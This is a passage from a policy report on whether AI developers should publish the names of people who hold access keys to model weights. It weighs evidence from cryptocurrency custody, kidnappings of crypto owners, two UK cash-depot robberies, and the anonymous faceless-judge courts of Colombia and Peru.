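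She qualifies this by noting that some of the network's computers were running an older version of the software without the flaw, and they rejected the block containing the false coins. Since 11 operators signed, at most four can have refused. If five had been using the older version, or a program written by somebody else, they could have blocked the theft automatically, without anyone having to notice it or take a risk.

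A human keyholder would probably have stopped it too. The reserve fell from about 4,205 bitcoin to 197, and 11 people would probably not have sent 95% of it to a small intermediary without a phone call. Liquid's customers expect their bitcoin within the hour, so it couldn't have asked people to approve every withdrawal, but it could have asked them to approve the large ones. SideSwap later acknowledged that it should have checked the size, speed and origin of withdrawals, and returned the 4 bitcoin fee it had earned on this one.

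An AI developer will be tempted to automate its keyholders' approvals for the same reasons. But if a keyholder's device released the key share without anyone reviewing the request, the keyholder's character and independence, which are the reasons for publishing a name, would not affect the decision. The developer would most likely write the approval software, which would give it great influence over all the keyholders at once. Automatic approval may be acceptable for restarting a server at night, but people should examine any request to move the weights.

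### Getting the bitcoin back

The attackers said they were benevolent hackers and returned about 3,400 bitcoin the next day. They wanted 10% as a reward for finding the flaw. Blockstream refused on 11 September, saying it did not want to set a precedent for extorting open-source developers, according to 品傳媒's *Liquid側鏈遭駭近2個月後補齊缺口 LBTC恢復1:1比特幣足額儲備* (2026), which draws on reports by The Block and CoinDesk. The federation had fixed the software by then, but about 600 bitcoin were still missing.

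The shortfall was covered in stages. EconoTimes calculated in *Liquid Reserves Remain Short of LBTC Supply After Blockstream Transfer* (2026) that the wallet held 4,018.95 bitcoin against 4,268.95 LBTC after a payment of 300 bitcoin on 2 November. Another 250 bitcoin closed the gap later that day. The federation did not disclose who had paid, but Samson Mow, one of its board members, said the money came from Blockstream. In early November, direct withdrawals were still subject to extra controls, and the federation was promising to publish governance changes within weeks.

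Customers recovered their money because a company with enough bitcoin chose to replace it, a remedy that doesn't exist for stolen model weights.

### Custodians that show their staff to regulators

Customers of a regulated custodian rarely learn who holds its keys, but regulators can require the custodian to identify those people. New York's 2015 virtual currency regulation requires a company applying for a licence to submit fingerprints and photographs of every employee who will have access to customers' funds. The fingerprints go to the state's criminal justice agency and the FBI. The company's principal officers also need a background report from an independent investigator. The regulation doesn't require the company to publish the names of employees with access to funds.

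The regulation is less specific about what those employees may do. It requires the company to hold as much of each currency as it owes its customers and forbids it to lend or pledge their coins without instructions, but it doesn't set a quorum for moving them. In 2023, the state's Department of Financial Services issued guidance telling custodians to keep customers' coins separate from their own and to explain to customers how they do it. The guidance concerns who owns the coins if the custodian goes bankrupt and doesn't cover who can move them.

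Under the European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (2023), a custodian must show its national regulator that the members of its management body are of good repute and have enough knowledge and experience. The regulator does not individually vet an engineer who holds a key but doesn't sit on the management body, although the custodian must employ people with suitable skills. The custodian must also have a policy for minimising the risk of losing customers' coins, or the keys to them, through fraud, hacking or negligence, and must give customers a summary of it on request.

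The CryptoCurrency Security Standard, a voluntary standard maintained by an industry body called the CryptoCurrency Certification Consortium, gives the most attention to keyholders themselves. It calls for checks on their references, identities and backgrounds. To earn a stronger rating, a custodian must use wallets that require several signatures and keep the keys in different places. The standard also rules out keeping two keys to the same wallet on one device. Following that rule would have prevented the theft from Humanity Protocol's laptop. An auditor examines the evidence, and customers see the resulting certificate.

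All of these rules are designed to keep out thieves, impostors and incompetents. A criminal record check will find a convicted fraudster, but not a loyal deputy who has never broken a law and would sign anything the chief executive gave him. This gap is tolerable in custody because customers mainly want their coins back and have a company to sue. The European regulation makes custodians liable for losses attributable to them, up to the coins' market value, so the owners have a financial reason to choose careful staff. Compensation would not be an adequate remedy if an AI company's leaders took control of a model for their own ends.

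A regulator inspecting a sealed register of people who held keys to model weights would therefore have to ask whether they were independent as well as honest. The rules on cryptocurrency custody don't require keyholders to be independent.

### What a customer can check after a replacement

Liquid can replace an operator without interrupting the network. The Liquid Federation's *Expanding Transparency* presents this as an advantage, and it is one for reliability. The federation has also published the code that operators run, including the part that coordinates replacements, so a programmer can check how they work. But the code doesn't show which company has taken over a key, or whether the new operator is a subsidiary of an old one.

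Even publicly visible reserves are easy to misread. Protos' *Adam Back says Liquid BTC is collateralized after dashboard problem* describes a few hours in which a popular website showed only 82.4% of the bitcoin that should have been backing LBTC. Adam Back, Blockstream's chief executive, explained that the federation had changed its addresses and that the website was still checking the old ones because its operators hadn't updated their software. Blockstream's own dashboard showed full backing throughout. The website could correct its mistake because the bitcoin was on a public ledger, but a customer who suspected that Blockstream controlled a new operator would have had no such record to check.

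A customer of a regulated custodian can see even less of a change in keyholders. The European regulation requires a custodian to notify its regulator before a new member of the management body starts work, but not before a lower-level keyholder does. The EU markets regulator's public register lists authorised companies and the services they may provide. New York's regulator must examine each licensed company at least once every two calendar years. If it learned about new keyholders only at those examinations, a company could replace three of five keyholders soon after one examination and use the new quorum for more than a year before the next.

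The CryptoCurrency Security Standard deals with replacements more directly. Under the standard, a custodian should follow a written checklist when adding or removing a keyholder and record who made the change. An auditor can use the record to confirm that a departing employee lost access. But the custodian writes the record, and the auditor reads it only afterward. This procedure works well for catching carelessness, but an auditor would detect a takeover only by looking for one, because replacing three keyholders satisfies the checklist as long as each change is properly documented.

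A cautious customer can ask a custodian to sign a message with the keys to its wallet, which proves that somebody still controls enough of them. The customer can also withdraw some coins to see whether the system works. Neither test identifies the keyholders, so both would succeed even if the chief executive had replaced every keyholder with a friend.

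## Coercion of people who hold access: cryptocurrency kidnappings and bank robberies

The main reason to withhold keyholders' names is to protect them and their families from violence. Most of the recent evidence comes from attacks on cryptocurrency owners, whom a robber can force to send large sums abroad within minutes. Security specialists call these crimes wrench attacks, after a webcomic in which thieves who can't break a laptop's encryption plan to hit its owner with a $5 wrench until he reveals the password. Two large cash robberies in the United Kingdom, in 2004 and 2006, more closely resemble an attack on a split key, because the robbers needed more than one employee to reach the money.

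### The first systematic study

Ordekian, Atondo-Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Wrench Attacks*, define a wrench attack as using or threatening force against an owner to take cryptocurrency. They looked for cases in interviews, online forums and news reports. The ten people they interviewed described 11 attacks. They found no reports in about 110 million posts on 36 underground forums, and three victims' accounts in 45 million posts on Bitcointalk, the largest cryptocurrency forum. They also collected 147 incidents from news articles, covering December 2014 to October 2023, mostly from a list kept by Jameson Lopp, co-founder of the bitcoin custody firm Casa. Of these, 105 met their definition.

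Burglary was the most common type, with 38 cases, followed by kidnapping with 24 and robbery with 23. Six were murders. The other 14 included confining people without moving them, blackmail, and thefts by partners or relatives. The attackers got what they wanted in 70 cases and failed in 29, and the articles didn't give the outcome of the rest.

At least 27 victims were professionals or public figures in cryptocurrency, and 25 of the incidents took place when people met to trade in person. Corrupt police officers took part in five incidents. Ordekian and colleagues found no relationship between a victim's experience with security and the chance of being attacked. They also doubted that owning little cryptocurrency was much protection, since attackers often assume that anyone connected with it has some. Attackers could make the same mistake about a keyholder who has nothing useful at home.

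The interviews suggest the news reports miss a great deal. Interviewees described 11 attacks, five of which involved friends, relatives or business partners, compared with only 11 of the 105 attacks in the news. Victims had reported just two of the attacks described in the interviews to the police. Some feared that identifying themselves as cryptocurrency owners would attract more criminals, and others doubted that the police would take them seriously. The sample is too small and unusual to show how many attacks go unreported. The researchers recruited half of the interviewees from an academic security conference, and all the victims had first volunteered as experts.

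The victims' silence still suggests a risk for a developer that keeps its keyholders' names confidential. A keyholder who receives a threat has to weigh the benefit of going to the police against the chance that an investigation will expose their role. Keyholders whose roles are already public don't have this concern and may report a threat sooner.

### More attacks, especially in France

CertiK's *2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report* lists 72 verified attacks worldwide in 2025, 75% more than in 2024. CertiK's *Intel3D H1 2026 Wrench Attacks* (2026) lists 52 attacks in the first half of 2026, including 33 in France. In the first half of 2025, there were 39 attacks, including 10 in France.

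CertiK sells security services, including assessments of how easily a criminal could build a profile of an executive, so it benefits when readers are alarmed. It describes a "Western European crisis", but it counted 35 attacks in the first quarter of 2026 and only 17 in the second, the same number as in the second quarter of 2025. Late reporting may explain part of the fall. Lopp's count for 2024, for example, rose from 24 in February 2025, when Roberts (2025) cited it in *Violent crypto robberies soar*, to about 41 by the time of The Block's *'A record year for wrench attacks'* (2026).

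The French government's count is higher than CertiK's. Laurent Nuñez, the interior minister, told industry representatives on 30 June that France had recorded 77 kidnappings, confinements, extortions and attempts in six months (Bayard, 2026, *Crypto-kidnappings : la France annonce une contre-attaque plus ambitieuse*). CertiK includes only attacks it can verify from public information, which probably explains most of the difference. If so, more than half of the French cases never became public in enough detail for an outside firm to count.

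The sources also disagree about 2025. Bayard gives 45 French cases for the whole year, whereas CertiK gives 45 for the first half alone. Bayard's figure fits better with the official total of 135 since 2023, because it leaves 13 cases for 2023 and 2024 combined. If Bayard's figure is right, the monthly rate more than tripled between 2025 and early 2026.

### Does being known make an attack more likely?

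At least 27 of the 105 victims reported in the news, about a quarter, were known in the cryptocurrency world. Measuring how much danger publicity adds would also require an estimate of how many cryptocurrency owners are publicly known, so that the rate of attacks on known owners could be divided by the rate on unknown owners.

If 10% of owners are publicly known, 27 attacks on them and 78 on everyone else would mean that a known owner runs about three times the risk of an unknown one. If only 1% are known, the ratio would be about 34. These estimates also depend on which attacks the press reports, and a kidnapped executive is more newsworthy than a student robbed of his phone. The last column below assumes that the press covers half of the attacks on known owners but only a tenth of the others.

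| Share of owners who are publicly known | Relative risk, if the press covers all attacks equally | Relative risk, if it favours known victims |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34 | 6.9 |
| 5% | 6.6 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 3.1 | 0.6 |

The same 105 attacks are therefore compatible with publicity being extremely dangerous or making no difference. The figure below 1 in the table shows how much the result depends on untested assumptions, and does not mean that fame protects anyone.

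Even a correct ratio would mix the effects of being known and being rich, since well-known owners probably have more to steal. A better test for keyholders would compare named and unnamed people with the same access and similar wealth. A few dozen council members and custody employees are too few for this comparison unless attacks on them are common.

There is some weaker evidence that publicity matters. Two of the victims Ordekian and colleagues interviewed had been attacked several times, and suggested this was partly because of their public status and early involvement in cryptocurrency. Eight of the ten interviewees recommended keeping a low profile. These opinions come from people with direct experience, but victims usually can't know how their attackers chose them.

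### A famous founder and a leaked address

David Balland, a well-known target, co-founded Ledger, a Paris company that makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys. In January 2025 kidnappers seized him and his wife, cut off one of his fingers and demanded a huge ransom. Ledger's executives received a video of his mutilated hand. According to Roberts, investigators paid one bitcoin to gain time and got lucky when they stopped a car driven by other gang members. French commandos freed Balland after two days, and he kept his fortune.

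The kidnappers tried to get money from Balland's colleagues, so his own ability to pay mattered little. Someone who kidnapped one of an AI developer's five keyholders could likewise send a video of the captive to the other four. A 3-of-5 quorum prevents the captive from unlocking the weights alone, but two of the others could still agree to help in order to save a life. The kidnapper would know where to send the video if the names were public, but he could send it to the company if they were secret.

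Other criminals look for victims in stolen records. A tax official in the Paris area allegedly sold files on wealthy cryptocurrency owners in 2024, including their addresses, phone numbers and holdings. Attacks in France rose from about 1.9 a month in 2025 to 4.6 a month in the first half of 2026. The increase came after the tax case became public in January and Waltio, a firm that prepares tax reports for cryptocurrency owners, disclosed a breach affecting about 50,000 users the same month. The analysis firm Chainalysis considers the tax official's leak the most likely cause of the increase, according to The Block's *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026* (2026).

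The timing suggests that the attackers used one or both sets of records, but doesn't prove it. The official had allegedly sold the files well before the increase, and news of her case would not have given anyone new addresses. Gangs may instead have copied one another after seeing the publicity.

The best-documented use of the tax official's searches targeted a prison officer, not a cryptocurrency owner. Protos' *No release for French tax agent who gave crypto investor details* reports that she found his new home address and gave it to men who then attacked him and his wife there. Someone had reportedly paid the attackers €800 in a dispute over phones found in a cell. According to Gizmodo, she admitted passing on the information but told a court that she had not known what the men would do.

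A keyholder for model weights could be in a similar position to the prison officer. A tax file would not normally identify someone as a keyholder, but it could supply the home address of a person whose name a criminal already had. In a country where such records leak, publishing a name comes close to publishing an address, even if the developer leaves the address out. Names are therefore more sensitive than they were when ICANN decided to publish them in 2010.

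Data breaches add to the problem of the dishonest official. A member of the Assemblée nationale asked the government about a 2026 breach at the French tax authority that exposed at least 678,437 people and businesses, and warned of a further leak that might cover nearly two million property owners. Since August 2025, French company directors have been able to ask for their home addresses to be kept out of the public trade register. This closes one source of addresses, but criminals still have the copies they already obtained.

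### Attacks on relatives

Relatives are often easier to reach than the person with the money. Chainalysis found that attackers went after family members or acquaintances in 25% to 30% of cases by early 2026, up from almost none in 2021. *Violent Physical Crypto Thefts Surge to $30m in Losses* (Muncaster, 2026) also reports that the share in France was over 40%. *Crypto Crime Escalates With Kidnappings, Cons and Human Coercion* (Insurance Journal) describes an attempt to kidnap the daughter of the chief executive of Paymium, a Paris exchange, in broad daylight.

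Many victims were at home with their families. On 8 January 2026 five men held a couple and their three children near Le Mans for 40 minutes to get an access code. *Une famille ligotée chez elle pour un code crypto* (Loupia, 2026) reported in late November that police had detained seven suspects. In April intruders tied up a mother, her two children and two grandparents for hours in north-west France and forced a transfer of about $820,000. In September four masked men held a family in the Pas-de-Calais and made the father transfer €40,000, according to RTL's *Pas-de-Calais : une famille séquestrée à son domicile* (2026).

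The last sum would be small even for a company executive, so a developer can't assume that criminals attack families only for millions. A keyholder can accept the risk of being named, but a child or elderly parent who shares the surname can't really do so. A developer that publishes names should at least offer protection to the household and let keyholders decline without explaining why. This may leave a list of people who have few relatives or live in gated homes, but they could still be independent of the company.

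### An owner can pay alone, but a keyholder needs a quorum

Keyholders, like cryptocurrency owners, have homes and families that a robber can threaten. But while an owner with an ordinary wallet can hand over everything at once, a keyholder in a 3-of-5 scheme can hand over only one key share, which unlocks nothing without two others.

The weights are also harder to turn into money than cryptocurrency. Chainalysis says cryptocurrency owners are attacked because their wealth can be transferred "instantly and irreversibly". A street gang with a few terabytes of model weights would need a buyer and the computers to run them, so a gang is more likely to attack a keyholder on behalf of a client or to demand a ransom from the company. This difficulty probably rules out many of the amateurs behind the French attacks, but few of the spies and organised criminals developers fear most.

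Chainalysis estimates that attackers obtained a payment in 67% of attempts in 2024, 49% in 2025 and 26% in the first half of 2026. It attributes the fall to a wave of attacks in France on less carefully chosen targets. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that each keyholder would independently give in with one of these probabilities.

| Chance that one keyholder gives in | Attackers reach three keyholders and need all three | Attackers reach all five and need any three |
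|---|---|---|
| 26% | 2% | 11% |
| 67% | 30% | 80% |

A quorum gives the most protection when attackers know only a few keyholders' names, because a full list would give them substitutes for anyone who refuses. These figures probably overstate the danger, because attackers would have to seize several households at about the same time, and the first failed attempt would alert everyone. They could also understate it, because a keyholder may give in when someone else's child is in danger.

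Making keyholders disappear would make it easier for an attacker to block access. But cryptocurrency thieves usually want a transfer to go through, so the French cases provide little evidence of how often someone would kidnap people to prevent one.

A quorum protects a keyholder from violence only if the attackers know about it. Ordekian and colleagues suggest that a multisignature wallet could let a victim plausibly say that he can't move the money alone. The attackers may not believe him, and they may hurt him while they find out. A keyholder's claim would be more credible if the AI developer had already announced, without naming anyone, that every unlock takes three people in different cities.

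### Northern Bank, 2004

Banks relied on two-person rules long before anyone split a cryptographic key. The usual way for robbers to defeat such rules is to take employees' families hostage and send the employees to work to get the cash, a crime known in Britain and Ireland as tiger kidnapping. Neither of the two institutions described here made public which staff had access to its cash.

On Sunday 19 December 2004, armed men took over the homes of two employees of Northern Bank's cash centre in Belfast. They held one man's family at home and took the other man's wife to a place he didn't know. On Monday both men went to work as ordered, stayed after closing and gave the gang access to the cash. The centre held more than usual because the bank was about to fill its cash machines for Christmas. One of the employees first carried out about £1 million in a bag, apparently as a test. A van then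 took the rest in two trips, bringing the total stolen to about £26.5 million. The police did not learn of the robbery until shortly before midnight.

The bank appears to have used dual control, since the gang seized two households and chose two men who were due to work on the same day. Seizing a second family was enough to defeat the control, because both employees worked in the same building and nobody elsewhere had to agree before the cash left. A rule of 2 of n with everyone on one site protects well against a dishonest clerk, but much less well against a group that can manage two kidnappings at once.

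The two men spent hours at work while the gang held their families, and none of their colleagues raised the alarm. Keyholders who join a ceremony or a video call could be under the same pressure without showing it. ICANN's ceremonies have witnesses and cameras, but these would probably not reveal that one of the three participating officers was acting under a threat to his family.

The gang clearly had good information, but no court has established that it came from an insider. Prosecutors charged one of the two employees with taking part, but their case collapsed in 2008 and the court found him not guilty. The police blamed the Provisional IRA, which denied involvement. The IRA was a paramilitary group with decades of experience in finding out where people lived, so if the police were right, the attackers may have been able to identify the two men without help from anyone at the bank.

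Northern Bank issued its own banknotes, so it withdrew them and replaced them with notes in different colours, which made much of the haul hard to spend. An AI developer would have no such remedy for stolen weights.

### The Securitas depot, 2006

On 21 February 2006, men posing as police officers stopped the manager of a Securitas cash depot in Tonbridge, Kent, on his way home. Others collected his wife and young child by telling them that he had been in an accident. The gang threatened to kill them unless he cooperated, and took all three to the depot in the early hours of the next morning.

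The manager could not let the gang in himself, because a colleague in the control room operated the doors. That colleague admitted the manager and a man dressed as a policeman. The robbers then overpowered the staff, tied up 14 of them and loaded a lorry with about £53 million. They left behind more than £150 million because the lorry was full.

A second person had to approve the manager's entry, but he had only a familiar face and a uniform to go by. Once the gang was inside, any additional employees became hostages and no longer added protection. The depot would have been safer if someone outside the building had needed to confirm, through a separate channel, that anyone should be entering the vault area at that hour.

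Ermir Hysenaj, who worked at the depot, helped the robbers by supplying information about it and secretly filming inside. An English court convicted him and four other men in 2008. Everyone who worked there knew who managed the depot, even if the public did not. Keeping keyholders' names from the public would leave a developer with the same weakness, since its staff would still know them.

| | Northern Bank | Securitas depot |
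|---|---|---|
| People the gang coerced first | Two employees and their families | One manager and his family |
| Second person whose cooperation mattered | The other captive employee | The colleague who operated the doors |
| How the gang got that cooperation | A second kidnapping | Deception, then force |
| Proven help from an insider | None | A depot worker |
| Approval needed from someone off site | Apparently none | Apparently none |

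These robberies show that a determined gang can succeed even when employees' names are unpublished. The number of robberies that secrecy prevented is unknown, because a gang that failed to identify the right employee would usually leave no trace. Both institutions also had a fixed site where criminals could watch people come and go. A keyholder who works for a university in another country and visits the developer once a year would be harder to find this way than a bank employee who commutes daily.

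### Protections that don't depend on secrecy

A delay gives someone else time to notice that a keyholder is in trouble. Ordekian and colleagues found two cases in which victims obeyed their attackers and started a transfer, but the exchange delayed it for 24 hours. The victims reported the transfers in that time, and the exchanges stopped them.

The right length for a delay depends on how long a gang can hold its captives. Twenty-four hours is more than enough when attackers leave after 40 minutes. But the Northern Bank gang held families for about a day, Balland's kidnappers held him for two, and CertiK describes kidnappers in Malaysia who held a South Korean man for four days in April 2026. A seven-day delay before model weights could leave a data centre would have outlasted all of these kidnappings. It would rarely inconvenience a developer that planned such moves weeks ahead, though it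 would be a serious nuisance after a fire.

Someone also has to be able to cancel the request during the delay, and that person should not be one of those who approved it. Otherwise kidnappers who can hold their captives long enough will wait out the delay. If any one keyholder could cancel a request, a gang that had captured three of five would still have to stop the other two from cancelling. But a single stubborn or compromised keyholder could then hold up every legitimate move, so the developer might let the others override repeated cancellations after a longer delay.

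The founder of a large cryptocurrency project told Insurance Journal that he had divided his holdings among vaults at four institutions. Each requires his signature in person and a seven-day wait, so it takes him a month to reach the full amount. He declined to be named because he was worried about kidnappers. The delays would still protect his money if kidnappers found him, but they might hurt him before they understood the arrangement, so he has good reason to want secrecy as well.

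Distant co-signers make an attack harder to organise. The Northern Bank gang had to take over two homes within driving distance of Belfast. If three keyholders live in Canada, Portugal and Japan, attackers have to act in three countries within the same few days. CertiK recommends spreading signers geographically for this reason, along with rules that stop any one person from moving everything. According to Roberts, the insurance startup AnchorWatch covers losses from violent robbery only if it takes part in a multisignature arrangement with the customer, and it may also require a time lock.

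AnchorWatch's prices start at 0.55% of the insured bitcoin a year, whereas insurance against hacking costs about 3% to 4%. This suggests that insurers think violence is a manageable risk once an owner can't pay an attacker without someone else's help. The comparison is imperfect because the customers and terms differ, and AnchorWatch doesn't cover theft by insiders.

A co-signer who approves every request would add little protection beyond being in a different place. Each keyholder should receive the schedule of planned moves in advance and confirm any unexpected move by speaking to people who did not send the request. CertiK also advises families to agree on emergency code words, which could help a keyholder raise the alarm. But a parent whose child is in danger may be too frightened to use one, so the scheme shouldn't depend on them.

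The third protection is to limit what a coerced person can release. Banks can keep less cash in one place, and the robbers in Tonbridge could take only what fitted in their lorry. Model weights are different because a thief needs nearly all of them for the model to work, and one complete copy is enough. Limits on how fast data can leave the developer's systems, like Anthropic's, would still slow the theft. If each key share could go only to an approved machine, a kidnapped keyholder could approve a transfer to one of the developer's own data centres, but could not hand over the share or send the weights to a computer the kidnappers chose.

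Bodyguards and police can protect people whose names are already known. Coinbase spent about $7.6 million on personal security for its chief executive in 2025, and the exchange Gemini spent about $2.5 million on each of its two founders. Protecting five keyholders at Gemini's rate would cost $12.5 million a year, which is small compared with the cost of training a leading model. The French interior ministry offers a cheaper option, a direct line to the police, and 724 people in the cryptocurrency industry had registered for it by mid-2026. Bayard reports that a victim in the Somme used the emergency number and police arrested the attackers within hours. But the register is also a government list of potential kidnapping targets, so its safety depends on officials protecting it better than the tax office protected its files.

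## Courts that hid their judges' names

In the 1990s, Colombia and Peru hid the names of judges who tried terrorism cases and, in Colombia, drug cases, so that armed groups could not find and threaten or kill them. Colombians called these judges *jueces sin rostro*, faceless judges. They held power over other people, as keyholders for model weights would, whereas a cryptocurrency owner who stays anonymous is protecting his own money. Defendants had good reason to want to know who was judging them.

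### Behind the mirror

The Seattle Post-Intelligencer's *Colombia's 'Faceless Judges' Fear Revenge As Names Go Public* (1999) reports that 278 Colombian judges and magistrates were murdered between 1979 and 1991. Pahl's *Concealing Justices or Concealing Injustice* (1993) reports that about 1,600 of the country's roughly 4,500 judges had received threats against themselves or their families. Drug lords went after judges who refused their bribes, according to *Columbia's Faceless Justice* (2000).

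Colombia opened special courts for drug cases in 1984. A 1987 decree created courts for a wider range of crimes and allowed the judges' identities to be kept secret, according to Cumaraswamy's *Report on the mission of the Special Rapporteur to Colombia* (1998), written for the United Nations. The system took its lasting form in November 1991 and soon had 82 judges. They either questioned defendants from behind a mirror, through a device that distorted the judges' voices, or tried the whole case on paper. They signed decisions with a number. Each court had a chief of security, and armed escorts took the judges to and from work.

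Peru copied much of this in May 1992, a month after President Alberto Fujimori closed Congress and purged the courts. Civilian judges tried people for terrorism in courtrooms inside prisons, sitting behind a one-way mirror. According to a United Nations report on Peru (1998), also based on a visit by Cumaraswamy, the sound system sometimes failed, so defendants and their lawyers couldn't understand the judges. Military judges tried the gravest cases, which the law called treason. Human Rights Watch's *Presumption of Guilt* (1996) describes military judges in ski masks and soldiers who put hoods on the defence lawyers before leading them in.

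Anyone in Peru who revealed a judge's identity could go to prison for five to seven years. A journalist who discovered that a judge was the prosecutor's business partner would therefore have committed a crime by reporting it.

### Who still knew the names

The state had to know who the judges were, since it appointed, paid and guarded them. In Peru the president of the Supreme Court, whom the government had appointed after the purge, chose which of the court's members heard terrorism appeals. All judges outside Lima reportedly held provisional posts, and the authorities could transfer provisional judges without their consent. The military judges were serving officers who depended on their superiors for promotion.

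Secrecy therefore did little against threats from inside the state, which were common in Colombia. Pahl cites a study by the Andean Commission of Jurists, a human rights group, that identified the source of 240 attacks on judges and lawyers. Drug traffickers accounted for 58 of them and state agents, including soldiers and police, for 48. Cumaraswamy also heard that Colombia's military high command was pressing prosecutors in these courts, whose names were hidden from the public, to pursue suspected guerrillas harder.

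Peruvian defence lawyers gave Human Rights Watch a similar account. They said that after newspapers reported a community leader's claim that released terrorists were active in his neighbourhood, the courts received instructions to be stricter, and convictions rose sharply. The account comes from lawyers who had lost cases, and no document confirms it. If they were right, the government could put pressure on judges whom no reporter could find and question. An AI company's leaders could put the same pressure on keyholders if they alone knew the keyholders' names.

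### Did secrecy protect the judges?

Colombia's chief prosecutor, Alfonso Gómez, said in 1999 that nobody had murdered a faceless judge since 1991. He was defending a system his own office used, and no independent count supports his claim. Even if he was right, there were so few anonymous judges that luck could partly explain the lack of murders. The 278 earlier murders amount to about one judge in 210 each year. The table applies that rate to the anonymous judges, assuming the murders were independent of each other.

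| Number of anonymous judges | Murders expected in eight years | Chance of none | Chance of one or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57, as in 1999 | 2.2 | 11% | 36% |
| 82, as in the early 1990s | 3.1 | 4% | 18% |

If none of these judges was murdered, that would be moderately good evidence that something was protecting them, especially since they tried the most dangerous defendants. But if Gómez overlooked even one murder, their record would be unremarkable.

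It is also unclear whether secrecy protected the judges. The large drug cartels collapsed during the same years, and the judges had bodyguards. One judge told the Associated Press in 1999 that he had once had 18 of them, and he still rode in an armoured car and took a different route to work every day.

Pahl reports that threats against judges fell by 80%, but he was writing little more than a year after the system took its final form. Threats would also fall first, because most people can't threaten a judge whose name they don't know. A cartel with money and informers might still identify him. Cumaraswamy, who visited in 1996, cites studies showing that attacks on Colombian judges in general had increased in recent years. Both reports could be true if the attackers turned to judges whose names were public, but nobody seems to have checked. Cumaraswamy found no reliable data for assessing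 the special courts' effects.

Most of the judges and prosecutors Cumaraswamy met in Peru did not feel protected. They told him their identities were quite easy to discover, particularly in the provinces and small towns. Because this testimony comes from the people the system was meant to help, it is more valuable than most of the evidence here, but neither country appears to have counted how many identities leaked. A developer who chose keyholders from the small circle of well-known security experts would probably face the same difficulty, because everyone in that circle could guess at the names.

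According to the information Cumaraswamy received, terrorists did not target Peruvian judges between 1992 and 1997, so he concluded that hiding them had been unnecessary. The main guerrilla group, the Shining Path, was still able to find and kill people it had singled out. A Peruvian human rights coalition attributed 222 such assassinations to it in 1995 alone. If the judges were as easy to identify as they said, the guerrillas were probably not trying very hard to reach them, and Cumaraswamy's reading is better than the alternative that secrecy kept the judges safe.

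### More convictions, and many wrong ones

Pahl cites an early estimate that Colombia's conviction rate rose from about 10% in ordinary courts to about 70% in the secret ones. In Peru, secret military courts convicted 131 of the 154 people (85%) they tried for treason between August 1992 and January 1993, according to Human Rights Watch. Secrecy may have given judges the courage to convict guilty people they would previously have acquitted out of fear. But both countries also made it much harder for defendants to defend themselves, which would by itself raise the conviction rate.

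Peru's results suggest that the second explanation explains a good deal. Human Rights Watch estimated in 1996 that at least 500 innocent people were in prison on terrorism or treason charges, about a tenth of everyone held on them. Fujimori accepted that some prisoners were innocent, and that August his government created a commission to recommend pardons. By November 1997 the commission had received 2,464 petitions and still had 1,742 to evaluate. Some 309 people had been freed by the time the United Nations report was complete, roughly 43% of the petitions the commission had dealt with, though it may have taken the strongest cases first. The Los Angeles Times' *Peru Frees 83 Unjustly Jailed for Terrorism* reports that more than 300 prisoners had been released by then, all of them convicted by faceless courts.

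Hidden judges were only one cause of these convictions. Police tortured suspects into confessing, the law prevented lawyers from questioning the officers responsible, and guerrillas could reduce their own sentences by accusing other people. Fujimori blamed the guerrillas' accusations. Named judges under the same rules would also have convicted innocent people, though perhaps fewer, because a judge who kept accepting worthless confessions would have become known for it. Human Rights Watch complained that nobody could identify and punish the corrupt or incompetent judges, or credit the good ones.

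Some of those judges had little relevant experience. Peru drew them from every branch of the courts, including those that settled land disputes, and a defence lawyer had no way to find out whether the judge behind the mirror normally handled land cases. Lawyers also told Human Rights Watch about a prison visitor who entered a courtroom by the wrong door and found himself on the judges' side of the glass. The judges' seats were empty, and a lawyer was pleading for his client, unable to tell whether anyone was listening. The story is third-hand and may be exaggerated.

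Colombia is a better-documented example of what can go wrong when nobody knows who is taking part. Its secret courts also allowed anonymous witnesses. In a 1996 case against oil workers' union members, the official who oversaw public servants found that some witnesses had been "cloned", meaning that the same person had testified more than once as different people. Prosecutors confirmed this for some of the testimony but refused to cancel the arrests. One person could similarly pose as several unnamed keyholders, or as several pseudonymous members of a security council.

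### How the secrecy ended

Peru had always described its faceless courts as temporary, but it postponed their end twice. Congress first set a deadline of October 1995 for the civilian courts, then extended it by a year two days before it expired. A second extension, in a law reproduced in Amnesty International's *Government rejects recommendation by UN human rights experts to abolish "faceless judges"* (1996), moved the deadline to 15 October 1997. The government met that deadline and also ended the anonymity of military judges, citing the reduced terrorist threat, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Country Report on Human Rights Practices 1997*. In 2003 Peru's Constitutional Court ordered a review of the faceless courts' trials.

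Colombia's system was due to expire on 30 June 1999. By then critics were complaining that it had spread to some 30,000 cases, far beyond the drug lords it was created to try. Peasants from guerrilla areas often ended up in these courts while powerful criminals found ways to avoid them, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *'Faceless' Justice in Drug War Faces Scrutiny in Colombia*. Days before the deadline, the government was still trying to extend the system, according to the New York Times' *Secretive Colombian Courts Survive Protests Over Rights* (1999). New specialised courts with named judges replaced the old ones.

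The 57 judges who lost their anonymity had taken dangerous cases on the understanding that their names would stay secret. The authorities still did not plan to reveal who had decided which case, but the judges suspected that the people they had imprisoned could now work this out more easily. A developer that promised its keyholders secrecy might also be unable to keep its promise, because a new law or a court order could require it to disclose their names. It should tell candidates about this risk before they accept the role.

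### The right to challenge a judge

The best-known ruling on faceless judges is *Castillo Petruzzi v. Peru* (1999). Peruvian police arrested four Chileans in Lima in October 1993 and accused them of belonging to a guerrilla group. Anonymous military judges tried them for treason, and all four received life sentences. The defence lawyers saw the case file, which was about a thousand pages long, for roughly an hour on the day before the verdict.

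The Inter-American Court of Human Rights found that Peru had violated the defendants' right to a competent, independent and impartial tribunal, mainly because the judges were soldiers. The armed forces were both fighting the guerrillas and judging them. A government minister appointed the members of the highest military court, and those members decided on their subordinates' promotions. The defendants would probably have won on this ground even if they had known every judge's name.

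The court added that defendants had "no way of knowing the identity of their judge" and therefore could not assess the judge's competence. It said Peruvian law made this worse by not allowing these judges to recuse themselves (step aside from a case because of a personal connection to it). The ruling contains only two sentences on the subject. The Inter-American Commission, which brought the case, had argued more broadly that secrecy made it hard to know whether a judge was impartial. Cumaraswamy likewise argued in both of his reports that nobody can tell whether a judge has an improper motive without knowing who the judge is.

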